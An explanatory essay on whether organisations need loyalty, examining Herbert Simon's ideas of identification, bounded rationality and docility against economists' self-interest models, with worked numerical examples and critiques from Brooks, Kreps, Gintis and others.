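# Do organisations need loyalty? Self-interest, group identification and bounded rationality

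## What is being asked: self-interest, loyalty and limited rationality

Firms and public agencies rely on people doing useful things that nobody has told them to do. Economists and organisation theorists have disagreed since the 1940s about why people do them. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), the American political scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, held that many members adopt the organisation's goals as their own, and that a theory based on self-interest alone leaves out a main cause of what organisations do. Many economists reply that good contracts, reputation and the prospect of future dealings can lead selfish people to behave the same way, or that loyalty is just one of the things some people want.

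Suppose a billing clerk in a company of 10,000 people notices late on a Friday that one invoice template drops the last digit of some customers' account numbers, so their payments go astray. The template belongs to another department, and her job description does not mention it. No bonus depends on fixing it, and her manager will never learn whether she noticed. She stays two hours to trace the error, and on Monday she puts up with the irritation of the colleague whose work she has corrected. If the lost evening and the awkwardness are as bad for her as losing $100, and the repair is worth $5,000 to the company, then the company gains far more than she loses, but she bears the loss.

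### Where contracts and orders run out

No contract could have listed the template in advance, because employment contracts are incomplete, meaning they cannot state what the employee should do in every situation. The clerk's two hours are an example of consummate effort, which the economist David Kreps defines in *Motivating Consummate Effort* (2016) as effort well beyond the job description, of a kind the organisation wants, in jobs where the tasks are many and ambiguous, the results are hard to measure and several people produce them together. Bonuses work badly in such jobs. If the employer measures only some of the results, employees shift their time towards those. If luck or colleagues affect the measure, employees want extra pay for the risk. Kreps concludes that pay for performance is difficult to get right in these jobs and, once right, expensive for the motivation it provides.

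Employers fill part of the gap with authority. *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) compares a sales contract, in which a buyer pays for a specified service, with an employment contract, in which a worker accepts a wage and lets the employer choose the task later, within limits. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) gave the example of a secretary. The employer does not know on the day of hiring which letters will need typing, and the secretary hardly cares which they are, so both benefit from postponing the choice. The zone of acceptance is the range of orders that an employee will follow in this way.

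An invented example shows why the zone has limits. An employer has two possible jobs for a worker, A and B. On the day, one will be worth $300 and the other $100, with equal odds. Job A costs the worker $80 in effort and job B costs $90. If they contract for A in advance, their expected joint gain is $200 − $80 = $120. If the employer may choose on the day, she always picks the $300 job, and the expected gain is $300 − $85 = $215. But if B is dangerous and costs the worker $400, an employer who considers only her own return still orders it half the time, because the wage is already fixed. The expected gain then falls to $300 − $240 = $60. The pair would do better to contract for A alone, or to put B outside the employer's authority.

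On this account a wage buys obedience within the zone, and nobody needs to be loyal. *Hierarchy and Protestant Ethic*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, instead reconstructs the model as a formal study of social domination and stresses the moral basis of the employment relationship. On either reading, authority won't get the invoice template fixed, because a manager can give orders only about faults she knows of, and only the clerk has seen this one.

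### Bounded rationality and identification

Contracts and orders cannot cover every situation, partly because of bounded rationality, Simon's name for decision-making by people with limited attention, knowledge and computing power. The classical model of choice assumes that people know every option, can work out the consequences of each and can rank them all on one consistent scale. In Simon's alternative, which he called satisficing, people form an idea of what would be good enough, look at options as they turn up and take the first that meets that standard. They raise the standard when good options are easy to find and lower it when they are not. A house seller satisfices if she decides on an acceptable price and takes the first offer above it. To maximise, she would first have to estimate the offers and costs that each further week on the market would bring.

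Simon saw organisations as a response to these limits. They divide a large decision among specialists and replace a remote goal, such as profit, with nearer ones that people can observe and measure. In a passage that *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) quotes, he defined an organisation as "the pattern of communications and relations among a group of human beings", and added that this pattern gives members many of the assumptions, goals and attitudes behind their decisions. A member identifies with the group when she judges her own decisions by its goals. Identification has a cognitive side, what she attends to, and a motivational side, what she wants. The clerk spots the missing digit because she thinks of the company's invoices as her business, which is the cognitive side, but she also needs the motivational side to stay until it is fixed.

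The group people identify with need not be the whole organisation. Kreps describes Beth Israel Hospital in Boston, which in the 1970s put a single "primary nurse" in charge of each patient's care. The nurses came to treat their patients' welfare as their own concern and went far beyond their duties. When insurers later changed how they paid, the hospital had to cut costs, and Kreps suspects that the nurses' attachment to their patients made this hard.

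*What Simon Says*, Naidu's introduction to Simon's later work on organisations, contrasts Simon's picture, in which networks, norms and heuristics are the basis of economic organisation, with economists' habit of explaining organisations by optimisation and efficiency. If people could calculate without limit, the part of the problem that comes from poor foresight would vanish, because they could foresee every fault and write a contract clause for each. Conduct that nobody can observe would remain a problem, since even a perfect calculator could go home on Friday and say that she never saw the error.

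### The arithmetic of a shared reward

Suppose the company tries to give its staff a stake by paying out 10% of profit in equal shares to all 10,000 employees. The repair raises profit by $5,000, so the pool grows by $500, and the clerk, who gave up $100, receives 5 cents of it.

If N employees share a fraction s of profit equally, an act that raises profit by G returns sG/N to the person who performs it. Someone who cares only about that return will act only if it exceeds the cost c. With the numbers above, G would have to exceed $10 million. Giving the employees all of the profit would raise the clerk's return only to 50 cents. The size of the group matters much more. In a firm of five people with the same 10% scheme, she would get her $100 back.

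If all 10,000 employees perform one such act each, profit rises by $50 million, the pool by $5 million and every share by $500, while each employee bears a cost of $100. Everyone is $400 better off than if nobody had acted, but any one employee could save $99.95 by not acting while the others do. Leaving others to make a contribution that benefits everybody is called free riding.

Kandel and Lazear (1992) wrote that the free-rider problem "would seem to choke off any motivational forces" from profit sharing in organisations of any significant size. They then analysed how peer pressure, shame, guilt and mutual monitoring might restore those forces. Evidence from workplaces partly supports the free-rider argument. Blasi, Kruse and Freeman, who study profit sharing and employee ownership, report that such schemes appear to work best in small groups, and that some workers admit to leaving it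 to someone else to act when a colleague shirks. But the argument makes a stronger prediction, that in a company of 10,000 a profit share should have practically no effect on a selfish employee, except through what colleagues do to one another.

### Two senses of self-interest

The clerk may still repair the template, but the profit share cannot be her reason if she is narrowly self-interested, meaning that she cares only about her own pay, effort, career and comfort. Oliver Williamson, the economist who founded the study of transaction costs, assumed a harsher form of self-interest that he called opportunism, or "self-interest seeking with guile", which includes lying and cheating when that is advantageous. The legal scholar Brooks (2018), in *Loyalty and Agency in Economic Theory*, objects that the standard models already allowed for dishonesty, so the new word added little.

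Loyalty means giving something up for the organisation without expecting anything in return. A clerk who stays late hoping her manager will hear of it is not loyal in this sense, although someone watching her that evening could not tell her from a clerk who is.

There is also a wide sense of self-interest, in which whatever a person chooses counts as her own preference. In this sense, the clerk served her own interest by repairing the template, and she would also have served it by going home. No conduct could count against the claim that people are self-interested, because their interests are defined by what they do. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen called this "definitional egoism" in *Rational Fools* (1977) and objected that it requires nothing of people beyond internal consistency. Brooks quotes George Stigler, a firm defender of the self-interest assumption, who also worried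 about the temptation to define a person's utility in a way that makes the hypothesis a tautology.

If self-interest is taken in the wide sense, to include whatever a person prefers, the dispute about loyalty is empty. Simon could agree that a clerk who identifies with her company "prefers" to help it, his opponents could agree that she helps it, and they would have nothing left to disagree about. The dispute has content only if self-interest is defined narrowly, or if theorists who count loyalty as a preference say in advance what people's preferences are. For example, they could make the testable prediction that the clerk will help when it costs her less than $150 but will stop if the company cheats its staff.

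### Three meanings of "needed"

If self-interest is meant in the narrow sense, models of self-interested people may predict behaviour wrongly unless they include loyalty. This can be tested by removing the selfish reasons for helping, such as pay, promotion, reputation and the risk of getting caught, and seeing whether people still help. Behaviour that both theories predict can't show which is right. Simon made this point about consumers in his Nobel lecture. Economists had treated the tendency of people to buy less of a good as its price rises as evidence that consumers maximise utility, but Gary Becker had shown that many other decision rules, some of them irrational, produce the same pattern.

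Loyalty may also be needed for a plausible explanation, when self-interest models fit only with assumptions that the theorist adjusts afterwards or with calculations that real people cannot make. Suppose the clerk thought there was a 3% chance that her manager would hear of the repair and give her a promotion worth $4,000 to her. Her expected reward is then $120, and a selfish clerk stays late. This is possible, but if the theorist chose 3% because 2% gives the wrong answer, the model has explained very little. Simon made a similar complaint about accounts of executive pay, which rises regularly with company size. He argued that deriving this pattern from profit maximisation required very particular assumptions about how managerial talent is distributed, whereas a simple custom, a fixed ratio between a manager's salary and that of the people directly below, gives the same result.

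Many economists would not accept plausibility as a test. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory is realistic enough if its predictions are good enough for the purpose in hand, so it does not matter whether clerks actually compute the odds of promotion. Simon answered that economists can observe how people decide, sometimes second by second, so a theory that misdescribes how they decide has made a false prediction. Much of the dispute over loyalty is a version of this older one. Friedman's standard may be enough for predicting how much effort a given bonus will yield, but it is a poor one for predicting what would happen if a company destroyed its employees' attachment to it, because that depends on how employees actually make decisions.

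In its most demanding sense, loyalty cannot be reduced to an ordinary preference. Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. A person who helps out of sympathy feels better when the other person does better, so helping also serves her own welfare. A person who acts from commitment chooses something she expects to leave her worse off, even counting her feelings. Sen thought that a single ranking of outcomes could not represent such a person, and proposed a richer structure that also ranks the rankings themselves. In *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality* he went further, arguing that people can reasonably follow rules of behaviour that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include the good of others. Evidence on this is much harder to find, because an observer can hardly distinguish a stable habit of following a rule from a stable taste for following it.

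### Three conceptions of loyalty in economics

Brooks sorts economists' treatments of loyalty into three conceptions, which he calls structural, characterological and behavioural. A small game from his paper helps distinguish them. A principal, someone for whom another person acts, has assets worth 2. An agent who manages them can double them to 4, then either hand over all 4 or keep 3 and hand over 1. An agent who cares only about her own payoff keeps 3. The principal foresees getting back only 1 for assets worth 2 and does not invest, so the extra 2 is never created.

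Structural loyalty comes from incentives. If keeping the money carries a fine of 4, the agent compares 3 − 4 = −1 with 0 and hands everything over, though her motives are as selfish as before. Brooks finds this idea in Adam Smith, who did not blame the clerks who managed Europe's colonial interests for enriching themselves, since they "acted as their situation naturally directed". Relational contracts are informal understandings that work in the same way, with lost business in place of the fine. People keep them because a breach would cost them more in future dealings than it gains now.

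Characterological loyalty is part of the agent's character or preferences. If betraying the principal would distress her as much as losing 4, keeping the money leaves her at −1, as it did with the fine, but nobody has to detect or punish anything. Brooks cites George Akerlof's idea of "loyalty filters", experiences such as a military academy that change what people value. He also cites Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers, who argue that firms can profit from managers who keep promises even when breaking them would pay, because staff and suppliers then dare to invest in the relationship. Models with identity utility, the satisfaction of living up to the ideal of one's group, also belong here. Brooks does not think such agents are really loyal to the principal, since they too serve their own satisfaction, and he notes that a selfish person who imitated them for a whole career might be economically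 indistinguishable from them.

Brooks (2019), in *The Economics of Fiduciary Law*, describes the third conception, behavioural loyalty, as allegiance to relationships or associations and to their rules of conduct. This kind of loyalty leaves the payoffs unchanged. The agent knows she would be better off with 3 and fears no penalty, but she hands over 4 because that is the rule for someone in her position. Brooks represents this with the Berge equilibrium, in which each player makes the choice that is best for the other. An agent who plays by it returns 4, so the principal invests. But the principal still has to know which sort of agent she faces, and the agent has to know when to follow the rule and when to look after herself. Brooks argues that both can learn this from the relationship's conduct rules, and that one function of fiduciary law, the law governing trustees and others who must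 act for someone else's benefit, is to publicise such rules.

An economist who thinks that structural loyalty is enough denies that organisations need loyalty in any of the three meanings. An economist who relies on character can grant that narrow self-interest predicts badly, or fits only with strained assumptions, and still treat loyalty as a preference like any other. Only the behavioural conception requires loyalty to be irreducible. Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, argued that economists who explain organisations solely through agency, opportunism and similar concepts "ignore key organizational mechanisms like authority, identification, and coordination". He could be right even if identification turned out to be an ordinary preference.

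## Simon's case that organisations run on identification

Simon came to the subject of loyalty by asking who makes an organisation's decisions. In *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, Simon (1997) pointed out that a machine gunner fights the battle and a major does not, yet the major probably affects the outcome more than any single gunner. The major decides where the gunner will stand and what his objective will be, but the gunner still has to decide when to fire. On this view, managers get results only so far as they influence the decisions of the people who do the work. Simon chose the word "influencing" over "directing" because giving orders is only one way to affect those decisions. According to *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations*, the other ways he stressed were training and the loyalty that an organisation cultivates in its staff.

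Simon treated a decision as a conclusion that a person draws from premises, which are the facts and values she takes as given. An engineer choosing a pump may take the budget from her boss, the flow rate from a colleague and the likely failure rate from her own experience. She can't consider every premise that might matter, so her decision depends heavily on which ones she starts from. She identifies with her group when she starts from its goals.

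In a 1988 interview quoted in Wikiwand's encyclopedia article on *Administrative Behavior*, Simon said he took the ideas of authority and the zone of acceptance from Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). He counted identification among the main new ideas in *Administrative Behavior*, along with decision premises and bounded rationality.

The 1947 chapter on loyalties is more ambivalent about identification than Simon's later writing. The head of a city's schools will notice a proposal's effect on children's learning sooner than its effect on their health, and a health officer will do the reverse. Each decides well within a narrow field but badly when the two goals have to be weighed against each other. Simon also distinguished attachment to an organisation's purpose from attachment to the organisation itself. If another agency could run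 a vaccination programme better, an official who cares about vaccination would hand it over, while one who cares about the agency would fight to keep it.

### Why pay and supervision fall short

By the 1990s Simon had turned these ideas into an argument against economists' explanations of the firm. He states it most compactly in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996), starting from the observation that nobody can run a large organisation from the centre. The top level of a big corporation typically allocates capital, picks senior executives and makes long-range financial plans, while people further down, closer to the facts, settle nearly everything else. Friedrich Hayek had praised markets because each participant needs to know very little, and Simon thought that organisations reduce what each person needs to know in much the same way. But while a shopkeeper who uses her local knowledge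 well keeps the profit, an employee usually keeps little of it, so a firm that delegates decisions depends on what its employees are trying to achieve.

Neither incomplete contracts nor obedience can settle this. Employees who want to disrupt an organisation without going on strike can "work to rule", doing exactly what the regulations require and nothing more. Simon's example was air traffic control, where this is enough to cause long delays. If following the rules exactly can disrupt an airport, its normal operation must depend on people doing a good deal that the rules do not require.

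That leaves rewards and supervision. Rewards run into the measurement problems that Kreps described, and supervision takes time. If a supervisor has eight stock planners who each make 40 judgement calls a week, and checking a call properly takes ten minutes, checking all 320 would take over 53 hours. She could check one in five in about 11 hours, and an economist would add that this may be enough. If guessing saves a planner $10 worth of effort, a one-in-five chance of a penalty above $50 will deter him. But the threat works only if the supervisor can tell a lazy guess from an honest mistake, and in judgement calls the two look alike.

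Simon's next premise is that employees and executives nevertheless make decisions by the organisation's goals every day, often at some disadvantage to themselves. He concluded that identification must motivate them, in addition to reward and enforcement. He wrote that no organisation could survive if it elicited only the behaviour that employees found selfishly rewarding and that supervisors could enforce.

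Simon argues by elimination, so his argument is weaker if he has left out an alternative explanation. Co-workers as well as supervisors can enforce effort, as Kandel and Lazear's analysis of peer pressure shows, and employees may feel rewarded by prospects that are not part of any bonus scheme. Simon also relied on common observation for the claim that people do more than pay and supervision can explain, and he did not measure how much more.

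Simon's claim about survival is too strong in any case. If firms had only pay and supervision, they would all share the same weakness, and the best-run ones would still survive. His milder claim, that organisations would be much less effective without identification, is better. Evidence can support or undermine it, because it implies that two organisations with the same pay and supervision will perform differently if their members identify with them to different degrees.

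### What identification does to attention

Identification has a cognitive side because attention is scarce. Suppose a company's tractor sales have fallen by 12%, and its sales manager sees ten possible causes, among them the price, late deliveries, a faulty gearbox and a new competitor. Each cause has five possible remedies, and each remedy would affect six departments, so a full comparison needs 10 × 5 × 6 = 300 estimates. At an hour each, they would take her seven and a half 40-hour weeks. Instead she considers only what the sales department can do. She looks at five remedies each for price and advertising and estimates only their effect on sales, which takes ten hours. The department's goal determines which facts she looks up and which options she considers, and it leads her to ignore the gearbox even though that may be the cause.

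In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Simon described how such a focus reinforces itself. The manager interprets ambiguous news in light of what she is already working on. She talks mostly to other sales staff, who share and confirm her view. The division of labour also filters the information she receives, so she gets customer complaints and monthly sales figures but not the factory's record of rejected parts. Even if she interpreted every report fairly, her picture would be lopsided. In the same year, Simon and DeWitt Dearborn published an early attempt to observe this, a study in which executives from different departments read the same business case.

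In *Simon on Social Identification* (2016), Rouslan Koumakhov traces group identification through Simon's writings and argues that it matters more to Simon's theory than most readers have noticed. Koumakhov quotes a 1993 article in which Simon called it "the major selective mechanism controlling human attention" in organisations and elsewhere. In Koumakhov's reading, people's value systems and mental pictures of the world link identification to bounded rationality. A group gives its members both, which lets them predict one another and interpret events in the same way. It also makes them imitate one another's opinions and conform.

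That reading fits the 1947 book well, because a decision there needs premises of value as well as of fact. It also explains why Simon thought identification useful even when nobody has to sacrifice anything. In his example, if a widget company's production and marketing departments each forecast next year's demand, the factory may build 80,000 while the sales staff promise 100,000. A common forecast is better, even if it is wrong, because both departments then plan for the same number. People who think of themselves as working for the company rather than for marketing will accept it more readily.

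Simon noted that an employee may identify with her section at one time and with her department or the whole company at another. This makes it difficult to predict behaviour from identification. If the manager ignores the gearbox, a theorist can say she identified with sales, and if she reports it to the factory, that she identified with the company. Identification explains either choice equally well unless the theorist can say beforehand which group she will identify with.

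### Pride, attachment and "we"

The motivational side of identification involves loyalty. In 1996 Simon described it as caring about what the group is trying to achieve and being ready to help, "even at some sacrifice of personal goals". He added that the group's goals in effect become personal goals. People divide the world into "we" and "they" and take pride in what "we" achieve, whether "we" are a family, a company or the local baseball team. In his 1991 paper, Simon used economists' language to make this point, writing that members gain utility from their group's successes.

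An employee who enjoys her company's success has a preference for it, and an economist can add that preference to a model beside pay and leisure. So Simon was claiming that economists had left out a powerful preference that comes from group membership, whereas Sen claimed that commitment lies beyond any ordinary preference. In Brooks's classification, the loyalty Simon described is characterological.

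Simon cited ethnic conflict, where people treat "we" and "they" very differently, as evidence that the attachment is strong. Such conflict shows that people will make large sacrifices for a group. But most people are born into an ethnic group and grow up in it, whereas they join a company for a wage and can leave with a month's notice, so the example is weak evidence of how attached employees usually are.

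March and Simon had been more specific in 1958, proposing that people identify more strongly with a group when it has prestige, when they believe its members share their goals, when they interact with one another often, when the group satisfies more of their needs and when they compete with one another less. On this account, a prize for the best salesperson of the month should weaken salespeople's attachment to their team, because it makes them compete with one another. Their book, *Organizations*, became one of the most cited on management, yet researchers have made few attempts to test its propositions.

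Simon wrote much more about what people who identify with a group notice than about why they care. *Perspective—Administrative Behavior* (2007), an essay on the book's place in the history of organisation research, offers a possible reason. To build a theory around decisions, Simon broke with earlier traditions and set aside habit and emotion, which the American pragmatist philosophers had treated as central to action. Attachment to a group involves a good deal of both. A theory that describes people mainly as processors of information can explain quite precisely how a goal narrows the search for options, but it explains less about why a nurse or a soldier comes to want the goal.

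*Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* criticises the 1947 book more harshly. Simon wrote there that members are expected to orient their behaviour to the organisation's objectives, and the essay objects that this presupposes the cooperation he needed to explain. Mixed motives and conflicts of interest hardly appear. The objection is fair to the passage it quotes, but in 1958 Simon and March listed the neglect of conflicts of interest among the faults of earlier administrative theory. Even so, the first version of his case described how organisations work when people cooperate but did little to explain why they do.

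### What Simon thought economists had left out

*Organizations and Markets* opens by criticising textbooks for concentrating on markets and treating firms as little more than points where transactions meet. New institutional economists had tried to do better by asking why firms exist at all. Their answer, which Simon associated above all with Williamson, relies on opportunism and on transaction costs, the costs of making and enforcing deals. When dealing with outsiders is too costly or too risky, a company hires people and does the work itself, but it then has to pay to supervise employees and reward those who follow its goals. Simon called such explanations "seriously incomplete" because they ignore authority, identification and coordination.

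Only identification has much to do with loyalty. Coordination often requires no sacrifice, as when drivers all keep to the same side of the road. A purely selfish person will accept authority within her zone of acceptance in return for a wage. An economist could agree with both points and still assume that people are self-interested.

But identification does affect the economists' own question of when a firm should make something rather than buy it. Suppose a part costs $50 to produce either way. Buying it adds $6 for negotiating and enforcing a contract, while making it adds $8 for bonuses and supervision, so the firm should buy. If employees' attachment to the firm cuts the cost of bonuses and supervision to $3, the firm should make the part. Simon observed that the boundary between firms and markets is often easy to move. Carmakers sell through independent dealers, for example, while fast-food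 chains mix their own outlets with franchises. He inferred that the advantages of the two are often nearly balanced. If he was right, a modest amount of loyalty could decide many cases, and a theory that leaves loyalty out would put the boundary in the wrong place.

Simon's charge was somewhat unfair to Williamson, who had built bounded rationality into his theory and later answered Simon directly. According to Naidu, Simon was also arguing against the dominant economic theories of organisation. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had explained hierarchy as an efficient way to monitor people who produce things as a team, and Ronald Coase had explained the size of firms by the relative cost of using markets. Economists in the tradition of Chicago and Hayek trusted competition to weed out inefficient arrangements. Naidu calls such arguments "Panglossian" because they imply that whatever exists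 is probably for the best, and reads Simon as replying that competition selects among organisations only weakly.

It is less clear how far economists have accepted the point. Naidu calls the 1991 paper foundational because he thinks people who study organisations have internalised much of it. Yet Akerlof and Kranton (2005) still described identity as a "missing motivation" in economists' picture of organisations, and compared the gap to the missing matter that had forced physicists to revise their model of the universe. Koumakhov finds that the social sciences took up Simon's account of identification much less than his account of bounded rationality.

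These judgements are compatible if researchers absorbed Simon's ideas unevenly. Bounded rationality spread widely, though in 1996 Simon complained that the macroeconomist Thomas Sargent had borrowed the term without the direct observation of behaviour that should go with it. Identification reached economics later, mostly through models that treat it as one more source of utility.

### From limited attention to loyalty

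The cognitive side of identification can exist without the motivational side, though Simon often presented them together, as though a person who sees the world from the company's point of view will also want to work for it. The sales manager who overlooks the gearbox may care only about her own career. She sees sales problems because she receives sales reports, her bonus depends on sales and she has no time for anything else. In the 1947 chapter, Simon listed personal interest in the organisation's success, through salary and advancement, among the causes of identification.

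A management consultant is an even clearer case. For three months she judges every option by its effect on her client's profits, more single-mindedly than many of the client's own staff. When the contract ends, she may do the same for a competitor. She uses the client's goals as a standard for analysis without wanting them for their own sake, and nobody would expect her to work an unpaid weekend for the client.

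Limited attention might still lead people to make small sacrifices. An employee absorbed in the company's problem may not notice that a different solution would have saved her half an hour or got her a better desk. She then makes a sacrifice for the company, but only because she overlooked the alternative. Limited attention cannot explain larger sacrifices. The billing clerk will hardly overlook giving up her Friday evening if it is worth $100 to her.

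Bounded rationality can help explain cooperation among selfish people, which weakens the case for loyalty. Simon reported a finding by the economist Roy Radner about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Suppose two people play ten rounds, and each will cooperate until the other cheats and then cheat for good. Each earns $3 in a round if both cooperate and $1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, he earns $5 and the other earns nothing. By cooperating throughout, each earns $30, but one of them could earn $32 by cheating only in the last round. Two perfectly rational players would foresee this, so each would expect cheating in the tenth round and have no reason to cooperate in the ninth. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they would cheat from the start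 and earn $10 each. Equally selfish players who want only a satisfactory payoff, and regard $30 as good enough, never start this chain of reasoning, so they can keep cooperating.

Limited attention therefore leads to loyalty only if people are also willing to act on the group's goals when they have noticed that doing so goes against their own interests. Simon asserted from the start that they are, based on what anyone can observe in an office, but in 1947 he did not explain why people wouldn't put their own interests first whenever the two conflicted. *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990) offers a reason. It argues that people who cannot check everything they hear do well to accept most of what their group teaches them, and that some of what they accept will benefit the group but leave them worse off. Simon called this readiness to learn from others docility. "Altruism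 and Economics" (1993) argues that economists should therefore give altruism, and the loyalty to organisations that goes with it, a weight comparable to that of economic gain.

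## Simon's evolutionary model: why loyalty could survive selection

Simon had to answer an objection from biology. If some people inherit a readiness to make sacrifices for others and have fewer children as a result, that readiness should die out after enough generations. Many evolutionary biologists had concluded that people help only close relatives and those likely to return the favour, which would make loyalty to an employer either calculated self-interest or a mistake. Simon accepted that natural selection works on the genes of individuals, the assumption he considered least favourable to altruism, but argued that altruism could still spread.

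In this debate, fitness means a person's expected number of children, and altruism means behaviour that raises other people's fitness and lowers one's own. Money and power count only if they lead to more children, so Simon remarked that Don Juan was presumably fitter than Croesus or Caesar.

### Why altruists lose in a simple population

Simon began with a model of the kind that population biologists used. A proportion p of the population are altruists and the rest are selfish. Everyone would have X children if nobody behaved altruistically. Each altruist has c fewer children because of her sacrifices, which add b children in total to families picked at random from the whole population. Since a proportion p of people make such a contribution, everyone gains bp on average. The expected numbers of children are:

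- altruist: X − c + bp
- selfish person: X + bp

A selfish person always has c more children than an altruist. With X = 2, b = 0.6, c = 0.2 and p = 0.5, an altruist has 2 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 2.1 children and a selfish person has 2.3. If children take after their parents, altruists fall from 50% of the population to 47.7% in one generation and to about 28% in ten. Yet a population of only altruists would average 2.4 children each, against 2 in a population without any, so this is the same free-rider problem as in the profit-sharing scheme.

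### Docility and its price

Simon changed one assumption. People depend on others for many years in childhood, and even as adults they get food and shelter only with other people's consent. They learn skills from others, along with what Simon called proper behaviours, the goals and attitudes that win other people's support. Docility, the readiness to learn this way, varies from person to person, perhaps partly for genetic reasons. According to *On docility*, a research note on Simon's theory of social learning, he took the concept from the psychologist Edward Tolman's 1932 book on purposive behaviour and had already used it in *Administrative Behavior*.

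Let d be the number of extra children that a docile person has because of what she learns. A society can slip some altruistic lessons in among the useful ones, and the docile person accepts those too. Her sacrifices still cost her c children. Simon now wrote the benefit to others as b(c), because it depends on how much sacrifice the society asks for. The expected numbers become:

- docile altruist: X + d − c + b(c)p
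- selfish person: X + b(c)p

Both types receive b(c)p, so it cancels, and the altruist has d − c more children than the selfish person. With the same numbers as before and d = 0.5, the altruist has 2 + 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 2.6 children and the selfish person still has 2.3. Altruists grow from 50% of the population to 53% in one generation and to about 77% in ten. Their share grows because they learn more, and they gain more from learning (d) than they lose by being generous (c).

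Simon compared the cost c to a tax on the benefits of docility. Altruism can't survive if the tax exceeds those benefits. If the society demanded sacrifices that left an altruist with 0.6 fewer children, and the benefit to others stayed at 0.6, the altruist would have 2.2 children and altruism would decline again.

The best level of tax depends on the share of the population that pays it. Suppose extra sacrifice brings diminishing returns, with b(c) equal to the square root of 1.8c, which gives 0.6 when c is 0.2. Altruists multiply fastest when p times the slope of b(c) equals 1, so c should be about 0.005 when a tenth of the population are altruists, 0.11 when half are and 0.45 when everyone is. Simon concluded that a society should demand little sacrifice at first and more as the number of altruists grows.

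Simon's model depends on people being unable to easily tell the lessons that help them from those that put them at a disadvantage, which he attributed to bounded rationality. Most people avoid hot stoves without ever having touched one, and believe that less cholesterol would be good for them without being able to judge the medical evidence. Many proper behaviours, such as driving on the right, carry no disadvantage. Because the lessons arrive together, someone who accepts them on trust accepts the disadvantageous ones along with the rest.

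### People who learn only the useful lessons

The model omits an obvious third type of person, who learns as readily as the docile but rejects every lesson that would cost them children. These screeners would have X + d + b(c)p children, or 2.8 in the example, compared with the altruists' 2.6. Altruism declines if screeners are common and may spread for a while if they are rare, but either way screeners keep gaining on altruists. If screeners started at 1% of the population and altruists at 50%, screeners would outnumber altruists after about 55 generations. Once the altruists had gone, everyone would have 2.5 children, whereas a population of docile altruists would have had 2.9.

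David Sloan Wilson, a biologist who defended group selection when few others did, heard the argument before Simon published it. Simon later offered to make him co-author, but Wilson declined. In Prosocial World's *Herbert Simon and the Sciences of the Artificial* (2025), Wilson recalls finding it "especially far-fetched" to use bounded rationality to rule out "selfish docility", since every human group is vulnerable to free riders. He also objected that guilt and shame, which Simon relied on to help enforce lessons that reduce the learner's own fitness, need an evolutionary explanation too.

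Simon gives a brief answer to the problem of screeners. Docility saves people the trouble of finding things out, and they lose much of that benefit if they examine each lesson before accepting it. If checking leaves a screener with k fewer children, she beats the altruist only if k is less than c, which is 0.2 in the example. She must also check accurately. If she rejects all the lessons that would reduce her number of children but also rejects half the useful ones, she has 2 + 0.25 + 0.3 = 2.55 children, fewer than the altruist.

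Someone might instead learn everything and only pretend to follow the costly lessons. Simon thought there were "probably severe limits" to how far such deception could succeed, and added that people would pretend only about lessons they had already recognised as costly. These points do not help much with conduct that nobody sees, such as the billing clerk's. When a sacrifice is as obvious to the person making it as hers is, the argument depends less on bounded rationality than on guilt, which Simon noted works even when nobody detects the offence.

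The economist Herbert Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, rebuilt the theory around such feelings. In his model, people can internalise a norm, coming to value it for its own sake and feeling guilt or shame when they break it. This helps explain why members care about a group's goals, a question Simon had largely left open. One gene gives people the capacity to internalise norms. A useful norm, such as good hygiene, raises their fitness, while an altruistic norm lowers it by a fraction s but benefits the group. The altruistic norm "hitchhikes" on the useful one because both depend on the same gene.

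Gintis found that the altruistic norm can persist if s is smaller than γ, which measures how strongly people outside the family pass norms on through schools, rituals or ostracism. If people also copy whoever is doing better than they are, the strength of that tendency, α, must be below (γ − s)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.3, a norm that reduces fitness by 5% survives if α is under 0.36, but one that reduces it by 25% survives only if α is under 0.07.

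Gintis argues that no gene for screening out costly norms evolves because norms carry no label that a gene could detect. He adds that if people became immune to one costly norm, others would take its place. This makes a perfect inborn screener implausible, but people can also screen norms by thinking, and he assumes that they do so only weakly. Morin (2013), in *Why culture evolves without being an inheritance system*, argues that the docility hypothesis "stands or falls" on the assumption that people fail to select and transform what they learn, to the point of harming their own fitness. He thinks this assumption needs much more scrutiny than it has received.

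When people learn a language, the part that helps them is hard to separate from the part that helps others. Mirolli and Parisi, in *How can we explain the emergence of a language*, simulated organisms that walk down a corridor towards a mushroom that may be poisonous. An organism near the mushroom can signal which kind it is, which can save the walker a wasted journey but doesn't benefit the signaller. When the organisms inherited their signals genetically and speaker and hearer were unrelated, useful signals repeatedly appeared and collapsed, because selection favoured bad signallers, which could cheat, over good ones. When they inherited only a readiness to learn the language from others, a useful language could emerge. An organism that learns the language can both understand warnings and give them, whereas few lessons at work are so closely linked.

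### Does society know better?

The docility model also needs d to be positive, so the lessons that people accept on trust must on average serve them better than what they would work out for themselves. If d were only 0.15 in the example, altruists would have 2.25 children, fewer than the selfish. Knudsen (2003), in *Simon's selection theory*, called this assumption, that social organisations know better than individuals, critical to the model. Knudsen suggested a way to justify it within Simon's framework and proposed a controlled experiment to test Simon's explanation of altruism against the kinship explanation.

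A group might know better than an individual for two reasons. If five people judge a question independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time. A group also keeps the results of trials that no single member could repeat. But its lessons can go out of date, and an employer has reasons to teach lessons that benefit the employer. A recruit told that "people here never leave before the work is done" may be learning how to succeed or may just be working unpaid hours, and at first she can't tell which. She can find out later by comparing her experience with that of friends in other firms, which is much harder for someone born into a society.

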